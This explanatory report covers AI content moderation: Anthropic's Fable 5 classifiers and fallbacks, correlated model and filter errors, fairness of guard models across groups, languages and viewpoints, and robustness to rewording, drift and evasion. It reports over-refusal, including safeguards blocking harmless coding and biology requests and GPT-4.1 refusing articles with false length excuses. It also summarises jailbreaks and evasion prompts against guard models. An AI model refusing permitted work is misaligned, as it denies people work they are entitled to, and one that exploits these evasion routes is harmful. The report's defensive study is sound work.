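Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, against using it to develop frontier language models, but this one did not notify the user. Anthropic's reason was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent people. After complaints, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. It then changed the safeguard so that these requests also fall back visibly to an Opus model.

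#### Five per cent of sessions, or nearly all of them

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions was an average, and outside testers ran into the safeguards much more often, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

| Test | How often the safeguards diverted or refused a task |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% |
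| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. Most people rarely ask about virology or software exploits, so the average trigger rate over all sessions is low, while a test made up of science questions triggers the classifiers constantly. The average is of little use to biologists, who at launch often paid more to use Fable 5 but received answers from Opus 4.8.

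How much the safeguards lower scores also depends on whether the weaker model answers the blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered them and 56% when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference between these rates doesn't reliably measure the safeguards' effect.

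#### What later versions changed

Anthropic has since made the safeguards stricter in some places and looser in others. The US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

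Anthropic said at the time that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin". Someone who finds a minor way past the classifier then reaches only the margin, and still can't get help with a real attack. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier model.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to allow and what to block, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Ordinary users who asked about their lab results or symptoms now usually got an answer from Fable 5 itself. Requests about virology, toxicology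 and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

Anthropic described no change to Fable 5 itself, so this 85% drop in fallbacks came from moderation work alone, without realigning the model.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, its hacking skills had grown, and Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic listed Fable and Mythos side by side in its table of test results for the first time. The cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

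Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can now apply for access to Mythos through expanded verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise finds no difference between the two except the safeguards.

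### When the model and the filter both fail

A filter adds more protection to an aligned model when the two make mistakes on different requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 forbidden requests, of which the model complies with 5% and the filter misses 10%. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail on the same request.

If the errors are independent, the filter misses 10% of the 500 requests that the model complies with. That is 50 requests, or 0.5% of the total. If the errors are correlated, the share that gets through is

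pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where p is the model's failure rate, q is the filter's, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first part, pq, is the overlap that would happen by chance. The second part is the extra overlap that comes from the correlation. With r = 0.3:

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025

| How the errors relate | Harmful answers that get through | Share of all forbidden requests | Share of the model's mistakes that the filter misses |
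|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | About 246 | About 2.5% | About 49% |
| Full overlap | 500 | 5% | 100% |

In all three cases the filter catches 90% of forbidden requests, so a company that tested it alone would get the same result each time. With full overlap the filter still adds nothing, because it catches only requests that the model would have refused anyway. (The correlation in that case is about 0.69 instead of 1, because the filter also misses 500 requests that the model handles correctly.)

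Making the model's and the filter's errors less correlated can help more than improving the filter. If the correlation is 0.3, halving the filter's miss rate to 5% would reduce the share that gets through from 2.5% to about 1.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 without changing the miss rate would reduce it to about 1.2%.

These figures are invented, but there are reasons to expect some correlation. If a company trains its chatbot and its filter from the same policy, an unclear rule may cause errors in both. If both learn from the same labelled examples, they can pick up the annotators' mistakes, and both will probably do badly on languages or slang that the examples leave out. A guard model that started as a copy of the chatbot may share other weaknesses with it. Deliberative alignment could add to the problem if the same model grades the chatbot's training answers and checks its live ones.

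A shared policy gives users consistent treatment and the company only one set of rules to maintain. But it also means that if the policy wrongly permits a harmful answer, both layers can apply the policy perfectly and still let the answer through. The formula doesn't account for this failure.

A company can estimate the overlap directly by running forbidden requests with the filter off, then checking how many of the ones the model complied with also get past the filter. To lower the correlation, it can train the filter on different data, build it from another developer's model, or add a check that uses different evidence, such as the model's internal activity or the account's history.

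### Do filters excuse weak alignment?

If moderation can make up for gaps in training, a company may stop trying to close them. Filters are quicker to change than models, and a filter that blocks bad answers also prevents the complaints that would reveal the model's weaknesses. Those weaknesses become a problem once someone uses the model without the filter.

The Fable 5 launch gives this worry some support. Anthropic acknowledges that its very broad biology classifier let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for better safeguards. But the remaining work was on the classifier, and the company's published assessment found the model about as aligned as its predecessor. This looks more like a company that moderated too much in order to launch than one that neglected alignment.

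The usual reply to the worry is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic describes each of its safety mechanisms as imperfect alone. On this view, developers should not omit a useful layer because another might improve. A company that waited for a model that never complied with requests it should refuse would probably never release one.

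That reply is right about the risk at any given moment, but the worry is about what companies will do over time, and adding layers doesn't change their incentives. Defence in depth also assumes that the layers fail on different requests and that each remains effective. In the illustration above, suppose the company puts less effort into aligning the model, and the model's failure rate rises from 5% to 20%. If the errors are independent, four times as many harmful answers get through, even though the filter is as good as before.

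The best protection against this is to keep testing the model with its filters off and publish the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's disallowed-content tests. The fallback model, which takes over blocked requests, needs the same scrutiny. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 worked on the fallback model.

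## Does moderation treat people and viewpoints equally?

Content moderation serves fairness when it keeps hateful or harassing material away from the people it targets, but harms it when its mistakes fall mostly on particular groups. Social networks have done both. Dai and colleagues cite research linking weak moderation on Facebook to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and attributing such failures partly to neglect of languages with fewer users. They also cite people from marginalised groups who reported that platforms removed their posts about hate speech but left the hate speech itself online.

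AI companies can fail in the same two ways, through a filter or through the model's own training. Researchers have tested some guard models separately, but many studies only count refusals, which can come from either source.

### Equal false positive rates and equal recall

A system has equal false positive rates if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages for every group. It has equal recall if it catches the same share of violating messages for every group. Groups can be defined by who writes the messages or by whom the messages are about. This choice matters because a wrongful flag mainly hurts the writer, while a missed insult mainly hurts its target.

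Suppose a service wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages overall. One group makes up 10% of users, everyone sends the same number of harmless messages, and the rate for that group is 3%:

| | Harmless messages | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Share of wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 700 | about 0.78% | 70% |
| All users | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 100% |

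The system is nearly four times as likely to flag a harmless message from this group as one from anyone else. A company that looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference.

Equal false positive rates do not guarantee equal recall, because false positive rates are measured only on harmless messages and recall only on violating ones. For example, a filter might detect most slurs against one religion but few against another. It could wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages about each religion, yet catch 90% of the abuse against the first and 50% of the abuse against the second.

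In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise attacks on nine traits, including race, religion and disability, using 46,781 English texts from 12 existing datasets. In the better models, the gap between the traits with the highest and lowest error rates was only about 3 percentage points for false positives but about 20 points for missed attacks, so an audit of false positives alone would have found little disparity.

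Checking each trait separately can also hide problems. For one of these models, RoBERTa-large, the miss rate on texts that attacked both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 44 points from the rate on texts that attacked only one of them.

Even a system with equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups may be unequal on precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For example, a system might have 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate for two groups, while abuse makes up 1% of the messages about the first group and 0.1% of the messages about the second. About 45% of its flags would then be correct for the first group and only about 7% for the second. An imperfect classifier can't equalise all three measures when groups receive different rates of abuse, so a company has to decide which inequality it most wants to reduce.

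### Which groups does moderation protect?

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots are equally likely to refuse a hostile request whichever group it targets. They inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and sorted the replies into refusals, partial refusals (which comply but add a disclaimer) and full compliance.

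| Trait | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

All three models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. The differences between groups were statistically significant for every model and trait except gender in GPT-4o.

All of these requests were harmful, so an ideal model would have refused every one, and the gaps are differences in recall. The least protected groups are mostly majorities, which is the reverse of the usual worry about bias. Differences in harm might justify some of the gaps, since an essay attacking Mexicans arguably does more damage than one attacking Canadians, at least in the United States. They don't justify the weak protection of Taoists, who aren't a dominant group in most countries. The models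 have probably learned which groups appear most often in examples of hate speech, rather than how much harm each request would do.

Khorramrouz and Levy also tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off, and again with the filter blocking only content it rated as very likely to be unsafe. The overall mix of replies barely changed, so the model's training probably accounts for most of the refusals. However, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the groups' results diverge, roughly doubled for each trait with the filter on, so the filter may have made the treatment of groups less equal. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran each experiment once and their automatic sorting often confused partial refusals with compliance.

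Guard models also detect some kinds of harm better than others. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with a general-purpose model and with DeBERTa, one of the small models they trained. The table gives F1 scores for telling biased text from unbiased text.

| Test set | Kind of content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1, 70b | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
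| ToxiGen | Toxic text written by AI | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BEC-Pro | Links between gender and jobs | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard 3 does as well as the others on open hatred but very badly on stereotypes. Although the researchers gave it a policy that covered social bias against all nine traits, it probably relied on its own training, which prepared it mainly for hateful and toxic content. DeBERTa had an advantage because it had trained on other examples from the same datasets. Few companies would want to block a message for mentioning a female nurse, so a low score on the last test may not matter much.

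The weakness matters more if a company treats its hate filter as proof that its chatbot is fair. A chatbot that writes reference letters could praise women for their warmth and men for their judgement without using a word that the filter would catch.

### Does it matter who is asking?

A model might also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to have sent it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who state their identity with users whose dialect suggests it. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some requests stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others didn't state an identity and were written in African American English, Singapore English (Singlish) or standard American English.

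Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one, while stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. When the request used dialect instead, the difference nearly disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and conclude that safety training makes models respond to explicit words about identity but not to subtler signs of it.

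Their counts support a more modest conclusion, because nearly all the failures were "soft refusals," in which the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| How the request was written | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 |
| Stated White or Singaporean identity (two sets of prompts together) | 848 |
| African American English | 116 |
| Standard American English, no identity stated | 95 |
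| Singlish | 16 |

Requests in African American English did slightly worse than requests in standard English with no stated identity. Writing in dialect therefore avoided the penalty for stating an identity but gave Black users no special access. The added personal details may have led the model to misinterpret requests, since stating a White or Singaporean identity also led to many more soft refusals than stating none, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. That explanation is less convincing for the gap between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White, because their requests differed by a single word.

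The dialect replies were also more negative in tone, by 0.016 for Singlish and 0.006 for African American English on a measure based on scores from 0 to 1. Few users would notice a difference that small. A larger concern is that many chatbots now remember personal details between conversations, so, as Haq and Saldías point out, someone who mentions their race once could receive worse service from then on without knowing why.

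Both models ran without a separate filter, so this inequality came from training. A company that audited only its moderation system would miss it.

### Language and location

Guard models can also fail in particular languages. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false and turned them into 440 templates for requests to write misleading articles. They translated the templates into eight languages, filled in people and places from 195 countries, and ran successive versions of Llama Guard on the 669,280 resulting prompts.

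| Language | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The newer version flags far more prompts, mainly because Meta added a category for defamation. Many of the prompts, such as one about full-time jobs falling throughout Joe Biden's presidency, still fit none of its categories, so we shouldn't expect a score near 100%. But this mismatch can't explain the result for Igbo, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria, because the prompts had the same content in every language.

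The high figure for Urdu is harder to interpret because the test contained no harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 may have detected more of the false claims in Urdu, or it may flag Urdu more readily whatever the content. An auditor would need the false positive rate to tell which.

The chatbots also treated countries unequally. Llama 3.3 wrote the misleading article for about 66% of English prompts about the United States and 83% of those about Eswatini. Across all countries, it complied more often for those that ranked lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index, though the correlation was modest (−0.36). In a smaller test judged by native speakers, it complied with at least 97% of requests in Nepali, regardless of the region they concerned. The guard model is therefore almost the only protection for Nepali speakers, and it missed more than half of the prompts in the larger test.

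Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues studied location as well as language in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 provocative statements and questions, translated them into 13 languages, and collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. They reached the online models through connections in up to 12 countries, so that the same question would appear to come from India or Brazil, for example. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation, and evasions, heavy disclaimers and misleading answers as "soft" moderation.

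The clearest evidence comes from comparing a single model's replies to connections from different countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time for connections from India, about 35% for Germany and about 29% for Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers ran Qwen 2.5 on their own servers, told it where the user was, and found no significant effect. This may mean that the services apply location rules outside the model, but the two tests used different models.

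Comparisons across countries are less reliable. Russia had the highest average moderation rate, 33.0% against 29.8% worldwide, but only three of the eight online models served Russia. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most of all 15 models, but not GPT-4.1, which moderated the least. Russia's higher average may therefore reflect which models were available there more than how any of them treats Russians.

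Moderation also varied by language, with models moderating 33.8% of Zulu prompts, 27.6% of German ones and 22.4% of Portuguese ones. Online models' moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for their other replies, so people who meet more moderation probably also get less information. But Lipphardt and colleagues' soft moderation category includes answers that most people would call good, such as disagreeing with the claim that gay people are a burden on society.

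Models may be overcautious in Zulu because they have seen little of it in training. Llama Guard 3 has the opposite fault in Igbo and lets nearly everything through. A company therefore can't predict whether its system will be too strict or too lax in a neglected language, and has to measure both kinds of error in each language.

### Topics and viewpoints

Between July and September 2025, Dai and colleagues tested whether models would repeat encyclopedia articles on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 2.4%. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on subjects that China censors heavily, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

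Refusal rates on some topics changed quickly. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against people who distribute abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers suggest that public controversy might have influenced the company, but they have no direct evidence of this.

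The percentages also look more dramatic than the counts because each topic had only about ten articles. The rise on abortion came from two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's stated reason was that they contained medical instructions. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as the reason, although the model had repeated hundreds of longer articles.

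To check whether the abortion results were due to chance, the researchers sent some articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. The model clearly tended to refuse articles on the subject, including ones associated with both sides. This doesn't show that it favoured a viewpoint. To test for that, researchers would have to send matched texts that argue for opposite positions in the same tone.

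Even a rule that treats all viewpoints alike can affect some people more than others. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the Moderation API's flags, and one flagged article covered human rights violations in Turkmenistan. A filter that reacts to any description of violence will tend to block people who document persecution more often than people who deny it, because denials describe less violence.

### Would more varied data and annotators help?

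One proposed remedy is to train guard models on examples from more sources, with labels from more kinds of people. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 existing datasets on subjects including hate speech, social norms and medical safety into one with about 166,000 prompts and 106 detailed categories. They used it to train GemmaGuard, a version of Google's Gemma 3, and compared GemmaGuard with other moderation models using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe content.

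| Model | GuardEval's own test prompts | Average on five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaGuard | 0.832 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.614 | 0.66 |

GemmaGuard leads on the first test partly because its training data came from the same collection as the test, so its smaller lead on other datasets is better evidence that variety helped. But after the same training, Microsoft's Phi-4 got worse at judging prompts on two of four tests, with its score falling from 0.86 to 0.71 on one of them.

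These scores measure accuracy and are little help in judging fairness. Machlovi and colleagues recommend monitoring performance for each group, but they publish no error rates by group. A model can become more accurate while treating groups less equally. In the earlier example, suppose better training reduces the false positive rate for the majority from 0.78% to 0.2% and leaves the smaller group's at 3%. Total wrongful flags fall from 1,000 to 480, but the smaller group's share of them rises from 30% to 62.5%.

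Majumdar, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that data can improve fairness, because they measured errors for each trait. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B only written instructions, its miss rates differed by about 60 percentage points between traits and its false positive rates by about 42. For the better models they trained on labelled examples, the gaps were about 20 and 3 points. Attacks on nationality and physical appearance remained hard to detect with every method.

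Neither study tests whether a more varied group of annotators would help. GuardEval reuses the labels that came with its 13 datasets, so it has more sources but no new annotators. Its creators do propose treating disagreement between annotators as useful information, and measure it with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose each label. If ten people split five to five on whether a message is safe, H is 1, the maximum for two labels. If they split nine to one, H is about 0.47. A company could send high-entropy messages to a person instead of forcing a single label on them.

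However, entropy doesn't show who disagreed. If one of ten annotators dissents, and is the only one from the group that the message insults, that opinion may deserve more weight than the other nine, but the low entropy makes the case look nearly settled. A majority vote would discard the dissent. Recruiting varied annotators is therefore of limited use unless the company also records who gave which label and decides in advance whose judgement counts on which questions.

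### What a looser filter costs

If a filter wrongly flags one group too often, raising the score at which it acts is only a partial fix, because the group's harmless messages often resemble the abuse it receives. A gay man may use a slur about himself as a joke, and a woman may quote a threat to ask what to do about it. A classifier that relies heavily on wording will give these messages much the same score as real abuse, so a threshold that lets them through will also let through some of the abuse.

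Suppose members of a group send 10,000 harmless messages, while other people try to get the chatbot to write 1,000 abusive messages about them:

| Filter | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Abusive messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (3% false positive rate, 90% recall) | 300 | 100 |
| Loose (1% false positive rate, 75% recall) | 100 | 250 |

With the looser filter, the group gets 200 fewer wrongful flags but is exposed to 150 more abusive messages. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and members of the group may disagree about that.

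These numbers are invented, but Majumdar, Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the opposite direction. Retraining their models with extra weight on under-represented kinds of examples reduced misses but increased wrongful flags.

| Model | Wrongful flags, before and after | Misses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 29.5% → 55.0% | 11.0% → 2.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 22.1% → 32.5% | 9.7% → 3.3% |
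| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 20.3% → 22.5% | 7.5% → 4.7% |

The trade-off was much smaller for DeBERTa than for GPT-2, so a better classifier reduces it. A company could also loosen the filter only for members of the affected group, but it would then have to know who they are, and abusers could pretend to belong. A more practical option is to keep the first filter strict and send flagged messages to a slower model that reads the whole conversation. That model has a better chance of telling a woman who quotes a threat from the man who made it.

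## Does moderation hold up when inputs change or users try to evade it?

Robustness in moderation means three things. A system's decisions should stay the same when someone rewords a message without changing its meaning. Its accuracy should hold as topics, slang and users change. It should also resist people who deliberately try to get forbidden content past it. These requirements need different tests. An average over many messages is informative for harmless rewording, but less so for deliberate evasion, because an attacker can try thousands of times and needs only one method that works.

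Many guard models perform poorly when the policy changes or the language is less common. Even in English, under a fixed policy, the results are mixed.

### Rewording ordinary comments

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four commercial classifiers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Cloud Natural Language API, and one from Clarifai. Most of the test data came from a public dataset of online comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The comments are labelled for toxicity and for any gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation they mention. The audit also used 1,147 Reddit comments from left-leaning and right-leaning political forums, and three graduate students labelled these comments by ideology.

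They reworded the comments in two ways. In back-translation, software put one sentence of each comment through German and back into English. In the other method, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the comment. They defined the robustness error as the change in the share of comments flagged:

error = |share flagged before − share flagged after|

The table gives the lowest and highest errors across the five sets of comments.

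| Classifier | After back-translation | After rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7–5.7% | 20.1–31.8% |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3–14.4% |
| Google Cloud | 2.8–6.4% | 8.8–17.4% |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9% | 5.4–12.8% |

All four classifiers handled back-translation fairly well but rewriting much worse. The error figures may understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For every classifier except Google Cloud's, most of the changes were from unsafe to safe. After rewriting, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged.

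Some of those changes were correct. Achara and Chhabra checked rewritten versions of harmful comments and found that 19 of 200 from Jigsaw and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless. If 16% is typical of the Reddit comments, harmless rewrites explain about a quarter of the 65% that OpenAI's classifier stopped flagging.

The rest are harder to judge because GPT-3.5 sometimes replaced offensive words with milder ones. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A politer insult may deserve a lower score under that definition but be just as bad as the original under a policy against hatred. The audit also used an OpenAI model that the company may since have replaced, so the ranking of the four products is probably out of date.

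#### What the audit found about fairness

Achara and Chhabra also compared how often each classifier flagged comments about different groups. Their main measure was the demographic parity difference:

|share flagged for minority groups − share flagged for the majority group|

They treated men, white people, heterosexual people and people with physical disabilities as the majority groups, and combined the remaining groups within each category. To account for differences in tone, they repeated the comparison using only comments that another model had rated negative.

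OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps overall, at 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. All four classifiers did worst on sexual orientation. In comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points, while its gender gap halved to 3.5.

Demographic parity doesn't account for whether a comment was abusive, so these gaps don't show that the classifiers made more mistakes about minorities. If comments about gay people contain more abuse than comments about heterosexual people, an accurate classifier will flag a larger share of them. A classifier that flags at random has almost no gap, and the researchers used one as their "always fair" baseline.

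Google Cloud's classifier came close to that baseline, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others. Some of its 16 labels cover sensitive subjects that aren't necessarily harmful. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 widened Google Cloud's gaps and narrowed Perspective's. The Jigsaw comments have toxicity labels, so the study could have reported each group's false positive rate and recall, which would have been more informative.

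### The same text with a different score

A classifier's decisions can also change when the text stays the same. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore a public collection of about 100,000 sentences (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The collection's creators had used Perspective's earlier scores, which run from 0 to 1, to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale.

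| Perspective score | Sentences when published (2020) | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A website that blocked everything scoring 0.75 or more would have blocked about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020 with the same settings.

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text, and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, 13 models got a different result and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although HELM had been running for only about six months. The researchers found no announcement that explained such large changes, and Perspective's operators had warned that they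 couldn't notify users of every update.

Jigsaw may well have improved the scores by retraining the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, accept that it had good reason to retrain, because slurs and coded language change. A frozen classifier would give stable scores but gradually miss more abuse. They object that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a record of changes, so users couldn't keep the old version while they checked the new one.

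Two routine checks would reveal most of these problems. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A company could rescore a fixed set every week to detect changes in its classifier. It would also need to label fresh samples of current messages to see whether what its users write has changed.

Even the first check will be impossible for Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service closes. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its operators won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. When the same tool does both jobs, a model can score well by reproducing the tool's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues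 have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can still study them after the closure.

A classifier may also do worse simply because its users are different. In results collected by Ghosh and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.856 on OpenAI's own test set and 0.588 on ToxicChat. Different violation rates may explain some of that gap, since AUPRC tends to be lower when violations are rarer. Even so, a company can't assume that a classifier that does well with one group of users will do well with another.

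### Choosing among guard models during use

Ghosh and colleagues propose running several guard models and gradually relying more on those that make fewer mistakes. Their system, AEGIS, gives every guard model a starting weight of 1. In each round it receives a message, collects the models' verdicts, and picks one model at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. That model's verdict becomes the decision. AEGIS then receives feedback on the right answer and updates each model's weight:

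new w = w × exp(−ηl)

Here l is the model's loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. The learning rate, η, controls how much each error counts. Suppose η is 0.05 and there are two models, A and B. Over 20 rounds, A makes 2 errors and B makes 8. A's weight becomes exp(−0.05 × 2) ≈ 0.90, and B's becomes exp(−0.05 × 8) ≈ 0.67. The chance of choosing A is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.67), or about 57%.

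| Rounds | Errors by A and B | Weights of A and B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 and 8 | 0.90 and 0.67 | about 57% |
| 200 | 20 and 80 | 0.37 and 0.02 | about 95% |

The preference is weak at first but becomes strong if the difference in quality lasts, and it can persist after that difference reverses. If A and B swapped error rates after round 200, B would need another 200 rounds to catch up, because the weights depend on total errors since the start. Ghosh and colleagues found that the method may adapt very slowly when the leading model gets worse. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which makes the method switch models more readily and makes it harder for an attacker to know which guard model has the most weight.

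The method has a mathematical guarantee about regret, which is the difference between the system's expected total loss and that of whichever single model turns out to have been best. With K models and T rounds, regret grows no faster than a constant times √(T log K), provided the learning rate suits the number of rounds. With a fixed rate such as 0.05, worst-case regret can keep growing in proportion to T. For three models, √(T ln 3) is about 105 over 10,000 rounds, or roughly 1% of the rounds, and about 1,048 over a million rounds, or 0.1%. With a suitable learning rate, the average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

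The guarantee compares AEGIS only with the guard models it already has, so if all of them miss a new kind of scam, AEGIS will miss it too.

Regret is also measured against the feedback, even when the feedback is wrong. If a reviewer wrongly treated African American English as abusive, the system would shift towards the guard model with the same bias, and its regret would still be low. User complaints would be a poor source of feedback because people complain much more about wrongful blocks than about receiving forbidden answers they wanted, so the weights would drift towards the most lenient model.

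In the experiment, GPT-4 supplied the feedback on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make errors, raise privacy problems or fail to follow a customer's policy, so they would prefer feedback from a compliance team. Because staff can't judge every message, they suggest short periods of feedback followed by much longer ones in which the best guard model runs alone under monitoring. This reduces the amount of human review, but if conditions change during a long period without feedback, the weights won't be updated until feedback resumes.

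### Resisting deliberate evasion

Unlike changes in slang, evasion is deliberate, and attackers study the filter and adapt to it. They can also attack a guard model directly, because it receives the same messages they send to the chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues tried 30 automatically generated evasion prompts on Llama Guard. Two-thirds succeeded against the original model, and one-third succeeded after further training on the AEGIS data. Many of the successful prompts made the guard model output nonsense or nothing. A system can reduce this risk by flagging any message that doesn't get a readable verdict.

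Anthropic's best-known defence is a set of classifiers that guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on "universal" jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. These jailbreaks matter more than an occasional bad answer because an untrained person would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

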